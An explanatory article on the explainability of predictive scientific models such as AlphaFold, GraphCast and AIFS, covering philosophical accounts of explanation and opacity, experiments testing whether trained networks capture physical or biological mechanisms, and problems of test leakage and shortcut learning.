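# Explainability of predictive scientific models: its role in verification, trust and discovery

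## What is a predictive scientific model, and what can be explained about it?

A predictive scientific model is a function fitted to data so that it can predict an outcome for a new input. A simple example is a straight line fitted to laboratory measurements. In several sciences, the most accurate predictive models are now neural networks, which are functions with millions of numbers that a computer adjusts to fit the data. These networks predict the shapes of proteins and the weather over the next ten days. Even if their makers publish all of these numbers, nobody can tell just by reading them why a network made a particular prediction.

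Explainability is the extent to which people can give such reasons. The debate about it concerns a practical question, whether scientists can safely use a model that nobody can explain, and an older, philosophical one, whether predicting a thing amounts to understanding it.

### How modellers fit and judge a model

Write the model as $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable numbers, or parameters. The modeller collects examples, each an input $x_i$ with its known outcome $y_i$, and chooses a loss $L$, a measure of how far a prediction lies from the truth. Training is the search for parameters that make the average loss small:

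$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The computer works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. A small loss on the training examples proves little, because a function with enough parameters can store the answers. Modellers therefore hold some cases back and score the finished model on those. The score estimates the model's reliability on cases like the held-out ones, and may not hold for cases that differ from them.

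DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best-known scientific example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that takes in the protein's amino acid sequence, the aligned sequences of related proteins, and the known structures of a few relatives where these exist. It predicts the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen. Its network has 48 successive blocks that update two tables, one about the aligned sequences and one about pairs of amino acids, with each table feeding into the other. The final part of the network starts with all the amino acids at a single point, then moves and rotates them to form the structure.

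Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold on structures that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, had released by 30 April 2018. They then entered it in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest that tests entries on newly solved, unpublished structures. AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms (a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide), compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. The median error was 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 protein chains released after the training cut-off and chosen to have no close relative in the training data.

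Weather services have long used numerical weather prediction, which starts from an estimate of the present atmosphere and solves the governing physical equations forward in time on a supercomputer. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) replaces the equations with a neural network of 36.7 million parameters. The network takes the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state consists of 227 quantities (temperature, wind, humidity and so on, mostly at 37 pressure levels) at each of about a million grid points. A ten-day forecast takes forty steps, with each output fed back in as input for the next. Lam and colleagues trained the network on data from 1979–2017 and tested it on data from 2018 onward. It beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, level and lead time.

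That rival forecast came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has since built its own learned model, AIFS. ECMWF put AIFS into daily operation on 25 February 2025, alongside its physics-based system, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures (ECMWF, 2025). Learned forecasting still relies partly on physics-based models. GraphCast was trained on a reconstruction of past weather that itself relies on such a model, and forecasts usually start from an estimate of the current weather that blends new observations with a short physics-based forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that forecasts from the observations alone.

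### Prediction and explanation before machine learning

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanation and prediction share one logical form. Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* sets out their schema, in which one deduces a sentence $E$ about the event from general laws $L_1, \dots, L_n$ and particular conditions $C_1, \dots, C_n$, all of them true. If the event has already happened, the deduction explains it; if not, the same deduction predicts it. Two counterexamples did much to discredit this symmetry. A flagpole of height $h$, with the sun at angle $\alpha$, casts a shadow of length $s = h/\tan\alpha$, and the height explains the shadow. The same laws let one deduce the height from the shadow, $h = s\tan\alpha$, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, a sharp fall in a barometer lets a sailor predict a storm but does not explain it,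 because a drop in air pressure causes both. Deduction alone does not show what causes what. Hempel later defended only half of the thesis with confidence, namely that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction.

Statisticians have also separated explanation from prediction. Leo Breiman's 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* contrasted statisticians who assume a form for the process that generates the data, and then estimate its terms, with those who treat the process as unknown and look only for a function that predicts well. He thought his profession relied far too heavily on assumed forms. Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) showed why the two aims can call for different models even when the data are the same. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts: noise that no model can remove, the square of the bias (how far the model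 is wrong on average), and the variance that comes from estimating the model on limited data. A researcher who wants the true causal structure tries to reduce the bias. A forecaster cares only about the total error, and may do better with a model known to be false if it has fewer terms to estimate and so less variance.

### The phenomenon, the model and the single prediction

People who ask for an explanation of a scientific prediction may want an explanation of the phenomenon, the model or the single prediction. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, illustrates the difference. Each of its chains folds around a haem, a small ring that holds an iron atom, and packs against partner chains. Explaining the phenomenon means showing why the chain has this shape, including which amino acids attract one another or repel water, what the haem holds in place, and how the partner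 chains press on it. Explaining the model means showing how AlphaFold turns sequences in general into structures. Explaining the single prediction means showing why AlphaFold placed the atoms where it did for this sequence, for instance which related sequences mattered and what the output would have been without them.

Haemoglobin also shows how much explaining a model's output can differ from explaining the phenomenon it predicts. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) quotes the biologists Perrakis and Sixma, who point out that AlphaFold accurately predicts the fold of a single haemoglobin chain, even though the chain would never exist by itself or without its haem. AlphaFold's input contains no haem. Training fitted the network to archived structures, and as Jumper and colleagues put it, the output is the structure most likely to appear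 in that archive, where haemoglobin chains have their haems and partners. A complete account of why the network gave this output could therefore leave out what holds the real chain in shape.

Partial explanations of single predictions do exist. Jumper and colleagues attached a separate read-out to each of the network's 48 blocks. Because the network runs over its own output several times, this produced 192 intermediate structures per protein. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, the structure kept rearranging for many layers before it settled. For another protein, LmrP, the network reached the final shape within the first few layers. The intermediate structures partly show how the network arrives at a prediction, but they are not a record of how the protein folds, since nothing in the experiment ties the network's layers to stages in the folding of a real protein.

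Sometimes the training procedure alone explains a trait of the whole model, and nobody has to look inside the network. For example, GraphCast's forecasts grow blurry at long range because it was trained to minimize squared error. When a storm might end up in either of two places, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the two outcomes, a weak smear over both places. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, note that overly smooth forecasts are typical of the first generation of learned weather models.

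The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that a network's complexity does not prevent us from explaining its outputs. They say that we can deduce an output from a list of every weight in the network and every value in the input, as Hempel required. Páez replies that such a list contains only particular facts about one artefact and no general law. He adds that nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings would predict equally well. That second objection seems wrong for any model whose parameters are public, since anyone can look them up. The objection about laws is stronger. But even if the list does count as an explanation, it would run to millions of numbers, and no reader could use it.

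### Opacity

The standard definition of this difficulty comes from Humphreys (2008), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. On this definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on knowing whether the result holds. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

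By this standard, older weather forecasts are also opaque, because no human could follow all of a supercomputer's calculations. But meteorologists have the equations behind those forecasts and know what the quantities in them represent. GraphCast's inputs and outputs also have physical names, but the values it computes in between do not.

Opacity is easily confused with secrecy, such as a company hiding its code, which disclosure fixes, and with an individual user's ignorance, which training fixes. (Humphreys's weaker definition does cover the untrained user, so the word "essentially" is needed to exclude that case.) Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets both aside and considers only the opacity that troubles skilled people who build and use the systems. AlphaFold illustrates the difference, since its code is open and its users include experts, yet they still cannot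 trace how a sequence becomes a shape.

A model is opaque if people cannot follow or survey its steps from input to output, even with full access to it. Complexity is closely related, but it is a property of the process itself, while opacity is a relation between a process and the people who try to know it. A payroll program of a million lines is complex, but a team can read it module by module and understand the whole. Speed does not make a process opaque either. Creel points out, against Humphreys, that a computer does even a trivial sum too fast to watch, yet anyone can inspect the steps afterwards. She distinguishes knowing which algorithm a program carries out, how the code carries it out, and what happened in one run on particular hardware and data. With a neural network, engineers know the training algorithm and can read the code, but they do not understand the function that training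 produced.

Philosophers disagree about Humphreys's definition of opacity. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds it too narrow, and Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity does not arise from human limitations. The meaning of "epistemically relevant" matters more. Juan Durán has proposed that the relevant elements are those that justify belief in the result. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, accepts that extensive testing might provide this justification even if the inner steps remain hidden. If so, users could have everything they need to believe a model without being able to read it. Boge replies that scientists ultimately want to understand phenomena, and that a justified prediction is only a start toward doing so.

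### Explaining afterwards, or building a readable model

People respond to an opaque model $f$ in two broad ways. One is post-hoc explanation, which applies a separate method after training. Some of these methods look for the input features that made a difference to one prediction. Others fit a simple surrogate model $M$, such as a small decision tree, so that $M(x) \approx f(x)$. The other way is to use a model that is interpretable by design, such as a short equation, whose form people can read directly.

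The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, objects that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would equal that model and make the opaque version unnecessary. This shows that a surrogate is inexact, but it can still be useful, as an inexact road map is. The remaining worry is that a user who has only the surrogate cannot tell where it differs from the model.

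Even a complete explanation of a model may not explain the phenomenon it predicts. For example, the formula $h = s\tan\alpha$ predicts a flagpole's height $h$ from the length of its shadow $s$ and the sun's elevation $\alpha$. The formula is fully interpretable, but it doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

Building physical knowledge into a network's design does not make the network readable either. AlphaFold's blocks update the relations between amino acids in triangles because distances in real space must obey the triangle inequality. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) adds layers that keep certain outputs within physical limits, and reports much better rainfall forecasts as a result. Engineers can explain why they added these parts, but that does not explain what the trained parameters do with them.

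### Supervising, testing, bounding and trusting

Scientists and the public make four demands of a predictive model that are easy to confuse with one another. None of them includes explanation by definition, so whether any of them requires it is an open question.

Supervising a model means judging its outputs and correcting them. How difficult this is depends on how soon the correct answer is known. ECMWF can compare an AIFS forecast with the physics-based one on the same day, and with the actual weather within days or weeks. A biologist with a predicted structure may need months of laboratory work to find out whether it needs correcting.

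Testing a model requires looking for its failures as well as averaging its successes. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's accuracy drops substantially when there are fewer than about 30 related sequences to align, and that it is much weaker on proteins whose shape comes mainly from contact with different chains. GraphCast did worse than the physics-based forecast mostly in the stratosphere, which its training loss weighted least. The researchers found all these weaknesses by sorting the errors, without looking inside the models.

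A bound is a guaranteed limit on how often or how badly a model errs, under stated assumptions. AlphaFold gives each amino acid a score for confidence in its predicted position, and across 10,795 chains these scores had a correlation of 0.76 with true accuracy. The scores are useful, but they are not bounds because they don't guarantee any level of accuracy for the next protein. The limits built into AIFS are not bounds in this sense either. They can rule out an impossible amount of rain, but a forecast within them can still be wrong.

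Trusting a model means relying on outputs that nobody has checked individually. Biologists already do this on a large scale. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports AlphaFold's predictions across human proteins. At the time, decades of experiments had covered 17% of the amino acids in those proteins, and most of the rest had no measured structure to compare with the predictions.

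## Does accurate prediction show that a model has captured the mechanism?

Accurate prediction alone is weak evidence that a model has captured the mechanism behind what it predicts. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) gives the example of Ptolemy, whose system of circles upon circles accurately predicted the positions of the planets from a false theory of the heavens. Biologists would have a good reason to rely on AlphaFold for unmeasured proteins if they knew it had captured the mechanism of folding, meaning the parts and activities that give a real protein its shape. The same mechanism operates in proteins unlike any in the archive, so a model that had captured it should keep working on them.

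The best-controlled modern test also uses planets. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His ellipses predict orbits almost perfectly, but they don't describe any other kind of motion. Isaac Newton's law of gravity implies the ellipses and also applies to tides and falling stones.

### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a neural network trained only on positions, the kind of data Kepler worked from, would arrive at Newton's theory. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the coordinates of every body at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins so that each position became a pair of symbols, or tokens. This produced 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer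 with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token.

The transformer predicted very well on solar systems it had not seen, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (a perfect predictor scores 1). Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet stays where it is.

To find out what explained this accuracy, Vafa and colleagues devised a test they call an inductive bias probe. Many functions can fit any limited set of examples, and a learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some kinds of function over others. A physicist who sees a few values of an unfamiliar quantity measured on planets will probably try to express it in terms of masses, distances and velocities. A network that had captured Newton's mechanics should also favor functions of those quantities.

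The probe starts from a theory, which the tester writes as a rule $\phi$ that assigns a state $\phi(x)$ to each input $x$. For orbits, the input is a sequence of positions, and the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The tester then invents a quantity that depends only on the state, $y = g(\phi(x))$, and computes it for a few inputs. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in this way, each with 100 examples and its own linear function $g$. They fine-tuned the transformer on each dataset separately, which means that they briefly continued its training on the new task. This gave 100 versions of the network, one version $\hat m_D$ for each dataset $D$. For any two new inputs they could now calculate

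$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j))^2\big]$$

This number is close to zero if the 100 versions give the two inputs nearly the same value whatever the quantity, and strongly negative if they do not. Vafa and colleagues calculated the same number for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state instead of the positions. The two sets of numbers should agree if the transformer sorts orbits by their Newtonian state, but they disagreed badly. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in almost the same state.

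In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Newton's law makes the force between two bodies proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems yielded five different formulas, all wrong, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. Three of the five did not contain the distance. The oracle for this test only looked up the two training cases with the most similar true states, yet symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law all five times.

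Vafa and colleagues say that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But a single fine-tuned network made all of the predictions, so the five formulas are probably poor fits to one irregular function. Under either interpretation, no short law describes what the network does.

The oracle also has access to the planet's mass, which the transformer cannot infer from positions because a planet much lighter than its sun follows the same path whatever its own mass. But the missing mass does not explain the transformer's failure. In the force test, the fine-tuning data already included two true force values from every test system, which left only the effect of distance to infer. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motions do reveal the masses. Symbolic regression on its force predictions gave $F \propto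 m_1/e^{r}$, which is also wrong.

In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, but the prompt did not label the numbers as forces. The test therefore measured whether the models would recognize an unlabelled force, which is a different skill from knowing the law.

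### Enough of the board to list the legal moves

Vafa and colleagues could tell more clearly what a network's inductive bias follows, if not the true state, when they studied the board game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an eight-by-eight board. They trained several kinds of network on the move lists of 20 million games, without showing them a board. The networks' top choice for the next move was legal more than 99% of the time, which suggests that they keep track of the board.

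The probe suggested that the networks keep track of only part of the board. The testers assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the networks on a hundred examples. They then checked whether different move sequences that lead to the same board received the same label, and whether different boards received different labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning.

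The networks were worse at telling two different boards apart when both allowed exactly the same next moves (0.46 for the transformer, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves). When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to draw the whole board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. This makes sense because the loss depended only on the next move, so the networks gained little from distinguishing boards with the same legal moves.

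Still, the networks had learned a good deal about the board. Othello training raised the transformer's accuracy at identifying which colour had more pieces from 75% to 96%. The probe was a much stricter test than counting pieces, because it assigned each board a random label unrelated to the board's features.

### When the same kind of network finds forces

In a February 2026 reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the orbit result to the transformer's setup. They changed three design choices and got networks whose internal activity tracked either Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces.

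Liu and colleagues first looked at the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with its own random list of numbers, so two neighbouring bins are no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from data which positions are close together. In the trained transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released, they found that the best linear read-out of a bin's true coordinate had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on distance, and distances are hard to compute from a poor map of space. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a linear read-out could miss a map that the network stores nonlinearly. Using fewer bins improved the map but made the predictions coarser.

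They therefore fed in the coordinates as ordinary continuous numbers. But the network's small errors then fed back into its later predictions and grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. To fix this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, the continuous version beat the binned one at every training set size they tried.

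Even then, the networks did not represent forces precisely until Liu and colleagues shortened the context, which is the number of past positions that the network can use. They looked for weighted sums of the network's internal values that matched the true force and quantities that describe an ellipse, such as its length and width. With a context of 100 positions, the $R^2$ was about 0.998 for the ellipse quantities and about 0.9 for the forces. With a context of two positions, it was about 0.9 for the ellipse quantities and about 0.999 for the forces.

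The reason lies in the form of Newton's equations. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, a planet at position $\mathbf r$ moves approximately according to

$$\mathbf r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\mathbf r(t) - \mathbf r(t-\Delta t) - \frac{GM}{\|\mathbf r(t)\|^3}\,\mathbf r(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at its present speed. The last term is the pull of the sun, where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ is the sun's mass. A network given only the last two positions can easily extend the straight line, but it must also compute the pull to get the next position right. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and predict the next point from the curve, without computing a force. Fitting many points also averages out noise, and the long-context networks predicted more accurately.

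Liu and colleagues' use of continuous coordinates assumes only that nearby places are alike, and their noisy training assumes even less. Their two-position context builds in much more physics. It assumes that the present position and velocity determine what happens next, which is a large part of what Newton had to discover, and Liu and colleagues chose it because they already knew the form of his equations. A scientist facing an unknown law could try several context lengths, but if she picked the one with the smallest prediction error, she would get a Keplerian model rather than a Newtonian one. Their data were also simpler, with one planet at a time and the same value of $GM$ in every system, so the pull depended on position alone. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 network by Lemos and colleagues that had even more physics built in. Its designers gave it Newton's laws of motion, and it recovered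 the law of gravity from orbital data.

The evidence for the "Newtonian" networks is a weighted sum that matches the force. This shows that the force is available inside the network, but not that the network uses it to make the prediction. The long-context network scored 0.9 for forces while apparently fitting ellipses, so a network can score fairly high without calculating forces. The Newtonian networks' score of 0.999 suggests that they do calculate forces, but a fine-tuning test like the one Vafa and colleagues ran would be stronger evidence, because it checks what the network does with a new task.

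Together, the experiments show that transformers can predict orbits very accurately with or without a precise representation of force, so we cannot tell from a transformer's accuracy whether it has one.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Orbits are a toy problem with a known answer, but chemistry allows a similar test on models that scientists use. Many drugs are ligands, small molecules that attach to a particular site on a protein. "Co-folding" models predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. AlphaFold 3, the best known of these models, places about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms of the measured position on one standard benchmark, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

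Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, changed the chemistry so that the ligand should no longer fit, and checked whether the models moved it. Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in place. Masters and colleagues replaced the eleven amino acids that touch ATP, first with glycine, which has almost no side chain, then with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, and finally with amino acids as unlike the originals as possible.

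With glycine, all four models tested left ATP where it was. With phenylalanine, which should fill the pocket completely, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 kept ATP entirely inside the pocket, and AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 still put it in or near the pocket. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a structure of MEK1 bound to an inhibitor, which was not in the training data. Three of the four models again placed the ligand in nearly the same position every time, and the fourth had not placed it correctly to begin with.

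They then altered the binding sites of 285 protein-ligand pairs and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position. Even among predictions with a confidence score above 80, between 42% and 52% had the ligand in its original place, depending on the alteration, compared with 78% for the unaltered proteins.

Nobody measured the altered proteins in a laboratory, so judging the models depends on estimating how those proteins would behave. Masters and colleagues did this with physics-based simulations of the CDK2 and glucose cases. ATP stayed bound 61% of the time in the normal CDK2 site and 42% of the time in the glycine version, but never in the phenylalanine or opposite-property versions. The glycine result is therefore weak evidence against the models, although it looks striking, and the other two results are much stronger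 evidence.

The models did respond to some changes. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one by one, blocking the hydrogen bonds that hold it to its protein. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of the pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, although the simulation still had it bound 81% of the time. Boltz-1 kept even the fully methylated sugar near the site, long after binding had dropped to zero. When the researchers made the negative part of ATP strongly positive, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 shifted it partly out of the pocket, and the other two models hardly moved it.

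Masters and colleagues offer a likely reason for the failures. Like the earlier AlphaFold, co-folding models take in aligned sequences and known structures of related proteins. After eleven changes to a protein, a database search will probably return the same relatives, so much of the input stays the same. Those relatives are a good guide to natural proteins, because evolution tends to preserve working binding sites, but they are misleading when an experimenter has deliberately destroyed the site.

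Later work points to a similar weakness with much smaller changes. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared the deformations that single mutations cause in proteins with those predicted by AlphaFold 3 and the newer Boltz-2. Both models had limited accuracy, particularly for mutations with strong effects. This matters for drug designers and protein engineers because much of their work involves making changes that have not arisen through evolution.

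### Switching genes on and off

Cell biologists often do not know the mechanism, but they can switch a gene on or off and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Several research groups have trained foundation models, large networks meant to adapt to many tasks, on measurements from millions of single cells, and claim that these models can predict the result of such an intervention.

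Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep networks. One dataset came from an experiment that had boosted 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single boosts and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. For comparison, the researchers used an additive rule. If $y^{\varnothing}$ is the (logarithmic) activity of all genes in untouched cells, and $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the activities after boosting gene A or gene B, the rule predicts

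$$\hat y^{AB} = y^A + y^B - y^{\varnothing}$$

In words, it adds up the two separate effects. All seven deep models had substantially larger errors than this rule.

The additive rule contains no biology, and it does well because most pairs of genes don't interact. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found a clear departure from additivity in 5,035 of 124,000 measurements, about 4%. Knowledge of the mechanism should help predict these departures, since they show one gene changing the effect of another. The deep models did no better on them than a rule that always predicts no change from the untouched cells. They rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and when they did they were usually wrong.

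When predicting the effect of boosting or suppressing a single gene that had not been altered in the training experiments, none of the models consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average result over all those experiments. The best method was a linear model that had learned from interventions in a different cell line. As with the barometer, measurements of untouched cells show which genes tend to be active together, but not which gene drives which. A modest number of interventions was more informative than measurements of millions of undisturbed cells.

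Other groups have found much the same. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports a simple baseline that outperforms the leading deep models. *Systema*, a benchmark of ten datasets, finds that simple averages perform about as well as three established deep methods. But Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that several newer benchmarks have found measures on which foundation models do better. The review considers the question unsettled and suggests that the choice of measure should depend on what the prediction is for.

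This case differs from the orbits and the binding sites because the models here did not predict well. Some of the original papers had judged accuracy against weak baselines, including a linear model that apparently predicted no change for every unseen gene. Before asking whether a model's accuracy shows that it has captured the mechanism, researchers should check that it predicts better than a rule with no mechanism can.

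### Training for mechanisms

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) take the orbit and gene results as signs that we cannot count on extracting a mechanism from a trained predictor, because the predictor may not contain one. They propose that the training itself should favour mechanisms, and call the resulting design a mechanistic world model.

Such a model would have a library of reusable mechanisms. Each mechanism lists the types of quantity that it takes in and gives out, together with a function that connects them. Gravity, for instance, would take two masses and a distance and give out a force. To explain a particular system, the model would assign the system's own variables to these places, so that the same mechanism could serve the sun and the Earth or Jupiter and one of its moons. Schematically, training would minimize

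$$\sum_{e} \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(e) + \Omega_p + \Omega_c$$

The first term is the prediction error summed over many different systems $e$. $\Omega_p$ penalizes complicated variables and mechanisms, and $\Omega_c$ penalizes a failure to reuse mechanisms across systems. A model with a separate force law for every group of solar systems would have a large $\Omega_c$ penalty.

Posner and colleagues say that no existing system fully implements this blueprint, and they acknowledge that larger predictive models might acquire some of the same properties without it. The orbit experiments also suggest a difficulty, because Kepler's ellipses are simple and reusable too, and for single planets they predict better than the Newtonian networks did. The penalties would presumably favour Newton's laws only if someone chose training systems that included motions ellipses cannot describe, such as that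 of a moon pulled by both its planet and the sun.

### What can tests from the outside show?

Except for the search for forces inside Liu and colleagues' networks, these experiments examined only the models' inputs and outputs. Such tests are good at showing where a model's predictions fail to follow a mechanism. If a model leaves ATP in a pocket full of phenylalanine, its predictions do not follow the physics of binding in that case, whatever happens inside it. The tests also work on models whose owners keep the parameters secret.

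They can also reveal which information a model relies on. Serre and Pavlick describe Centaur, a language model fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. In some experiments it predicted accurately even when researchers withheld the task description, apparently by using patterns in the sequence of earlier choices. The people in those experiments had to understand the task to do it, so the model must have reached its predictions in a different way.

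A passed test shows only that the model behaves as the mechanism would in the cases tried, and other mechanisms might behave the same way in those cases. Kepler's and Newton's laws predict the same path for a single planet, so accurate predictions for single planets can't distinguish between them. Adding a second, heavy planet would, because its pull bends the first planet's orbit out of an exact ellipse. Vafa and colleagues left such pulls out of their simulations, so they never gave their transformer a case in which ellipses would fail. Testing whether a model has captured a mechanism therefore requires cases for which plausible rival mechanisms predict different results. Equally accurate models can still differ internally in ways that no available case reveals.

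Choosing such cases requires some knowledge of the right answer. Vafa and colleagues could test for Newton's mechanics because Newton had already worked it out, and they list their method's need for a postulated theory as a limitation. Masters and colleagues relied on established chemistry. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had no theory of how the genes interact, but they had experiments that showed the result. Without a theory or a feasible experiment, scientists have nothing to compare the model's behaviour with.

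## How far can an unexplained model be tested?

It is easier to find out how often a model is right than whether it has captured a mechanism. Measuring accuracy requires new cases, their true outcomes and a scoring rule, but not an understanding of the model. The argument for relying on tests alone is that most users care mainly about accuracy. For example, a correct storm warning can save lives even if no one can explain how the model produced it.

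### Blind tests

Most modellers test on held-out data. The weakness of this method is that the modeller has the answers, so she can score the model, adjust it and score it again. After enough rounds she will have tuned it to the held-out cases without training on them.

In CASP, the contest that AlphaFold entered in 2020, entrants submit their predictions before they can see the real protein shapes, so AlphaFold's large lead there can't come from tuning to the answers. Weather services have an even stricter test, because nobody knows the outcome when they issue a forecast. They make new forecasts for the whole globe every day and compare each one with what happened.

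These tests are strong because the outcomes are unknown in advance, the trials are numerous enough for luck to even out, and the scoring is fixed beforehand. Fixing the scoring matters because every finite sequence of results fails some test for randomness, as Deutsch (2016) notes in *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory*. A tester who picks the statistical test after seeing the results can always find one that counts against the model, and a tester who wants the model to pass has much the same freedom. Weather forecasting has far more trials than CASP, though fewer than it seems, since one heatwave covers many neighbouring grid points.

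Few scientific models are tested this well. Most have only a held-out score, which can be high for reasons unrelated to how well the model will work in use.

### Leaked answers

A model can score well on a test because of leakage, a false link between inputs and answers that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Suppose a hospital has several scans of each patient, and a researcher divides the scans at random into a training set and a test set. Many patients will appear in both sets, and a model can score well by recognizing the patient instead of the disease.

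Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, searched for papers reporting errors in their own fields' machine-learning research. Their preprint lists 20 such papers from 17 fields, which together found errors affecting 329 studies. All 20 reported leakage, and six reported more than one type. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, partly because errors in a study's code may not show in the published paper. The survey doesn't show what share of such research has the problem, since it did not count the sound studies.

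Finding out whether test data leaked into training requires knowledge of the data but not of the model's inner workings. A blind test prevents direct leaks because the answers, such as next Tuesday's weather, aren't available when the model is trained. It protects less well against near-duplicates, such as a new protein that closely resembles one in the archive, so AlphaFold's developers also tested it on protein chains with no close relative in the training data.

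### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) applied post-hoc explanation methods to such networks and found that the networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. They also found that networks that had seemed accurate failed on images from new hospitals.

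DeGrave and colleagues blame the way researchers gathered the images. If the images of infected patients come from one group of hospitals and the other images from another group, anything that identifies the hospital also predicts the diagnosis. Such a feature is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the outcome in the training data but has no stable connection with it. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* gives the patient's position and text on the image as examples. It also cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and names shortcuts as a major reason. Held-out images can't reveal a shortcut if they come from the same collection, because the shortcut works on them too.

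Testing in another hospital is the natural way to catch a model that relies on something other than the disease, and it caught these networks. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that a model can pass such a test without relying on the disease. If hospitals everywhere X-ray their sickest patients lying down, a model that detects the position will do well in all of them, but may still miss an infected patient who can stand.

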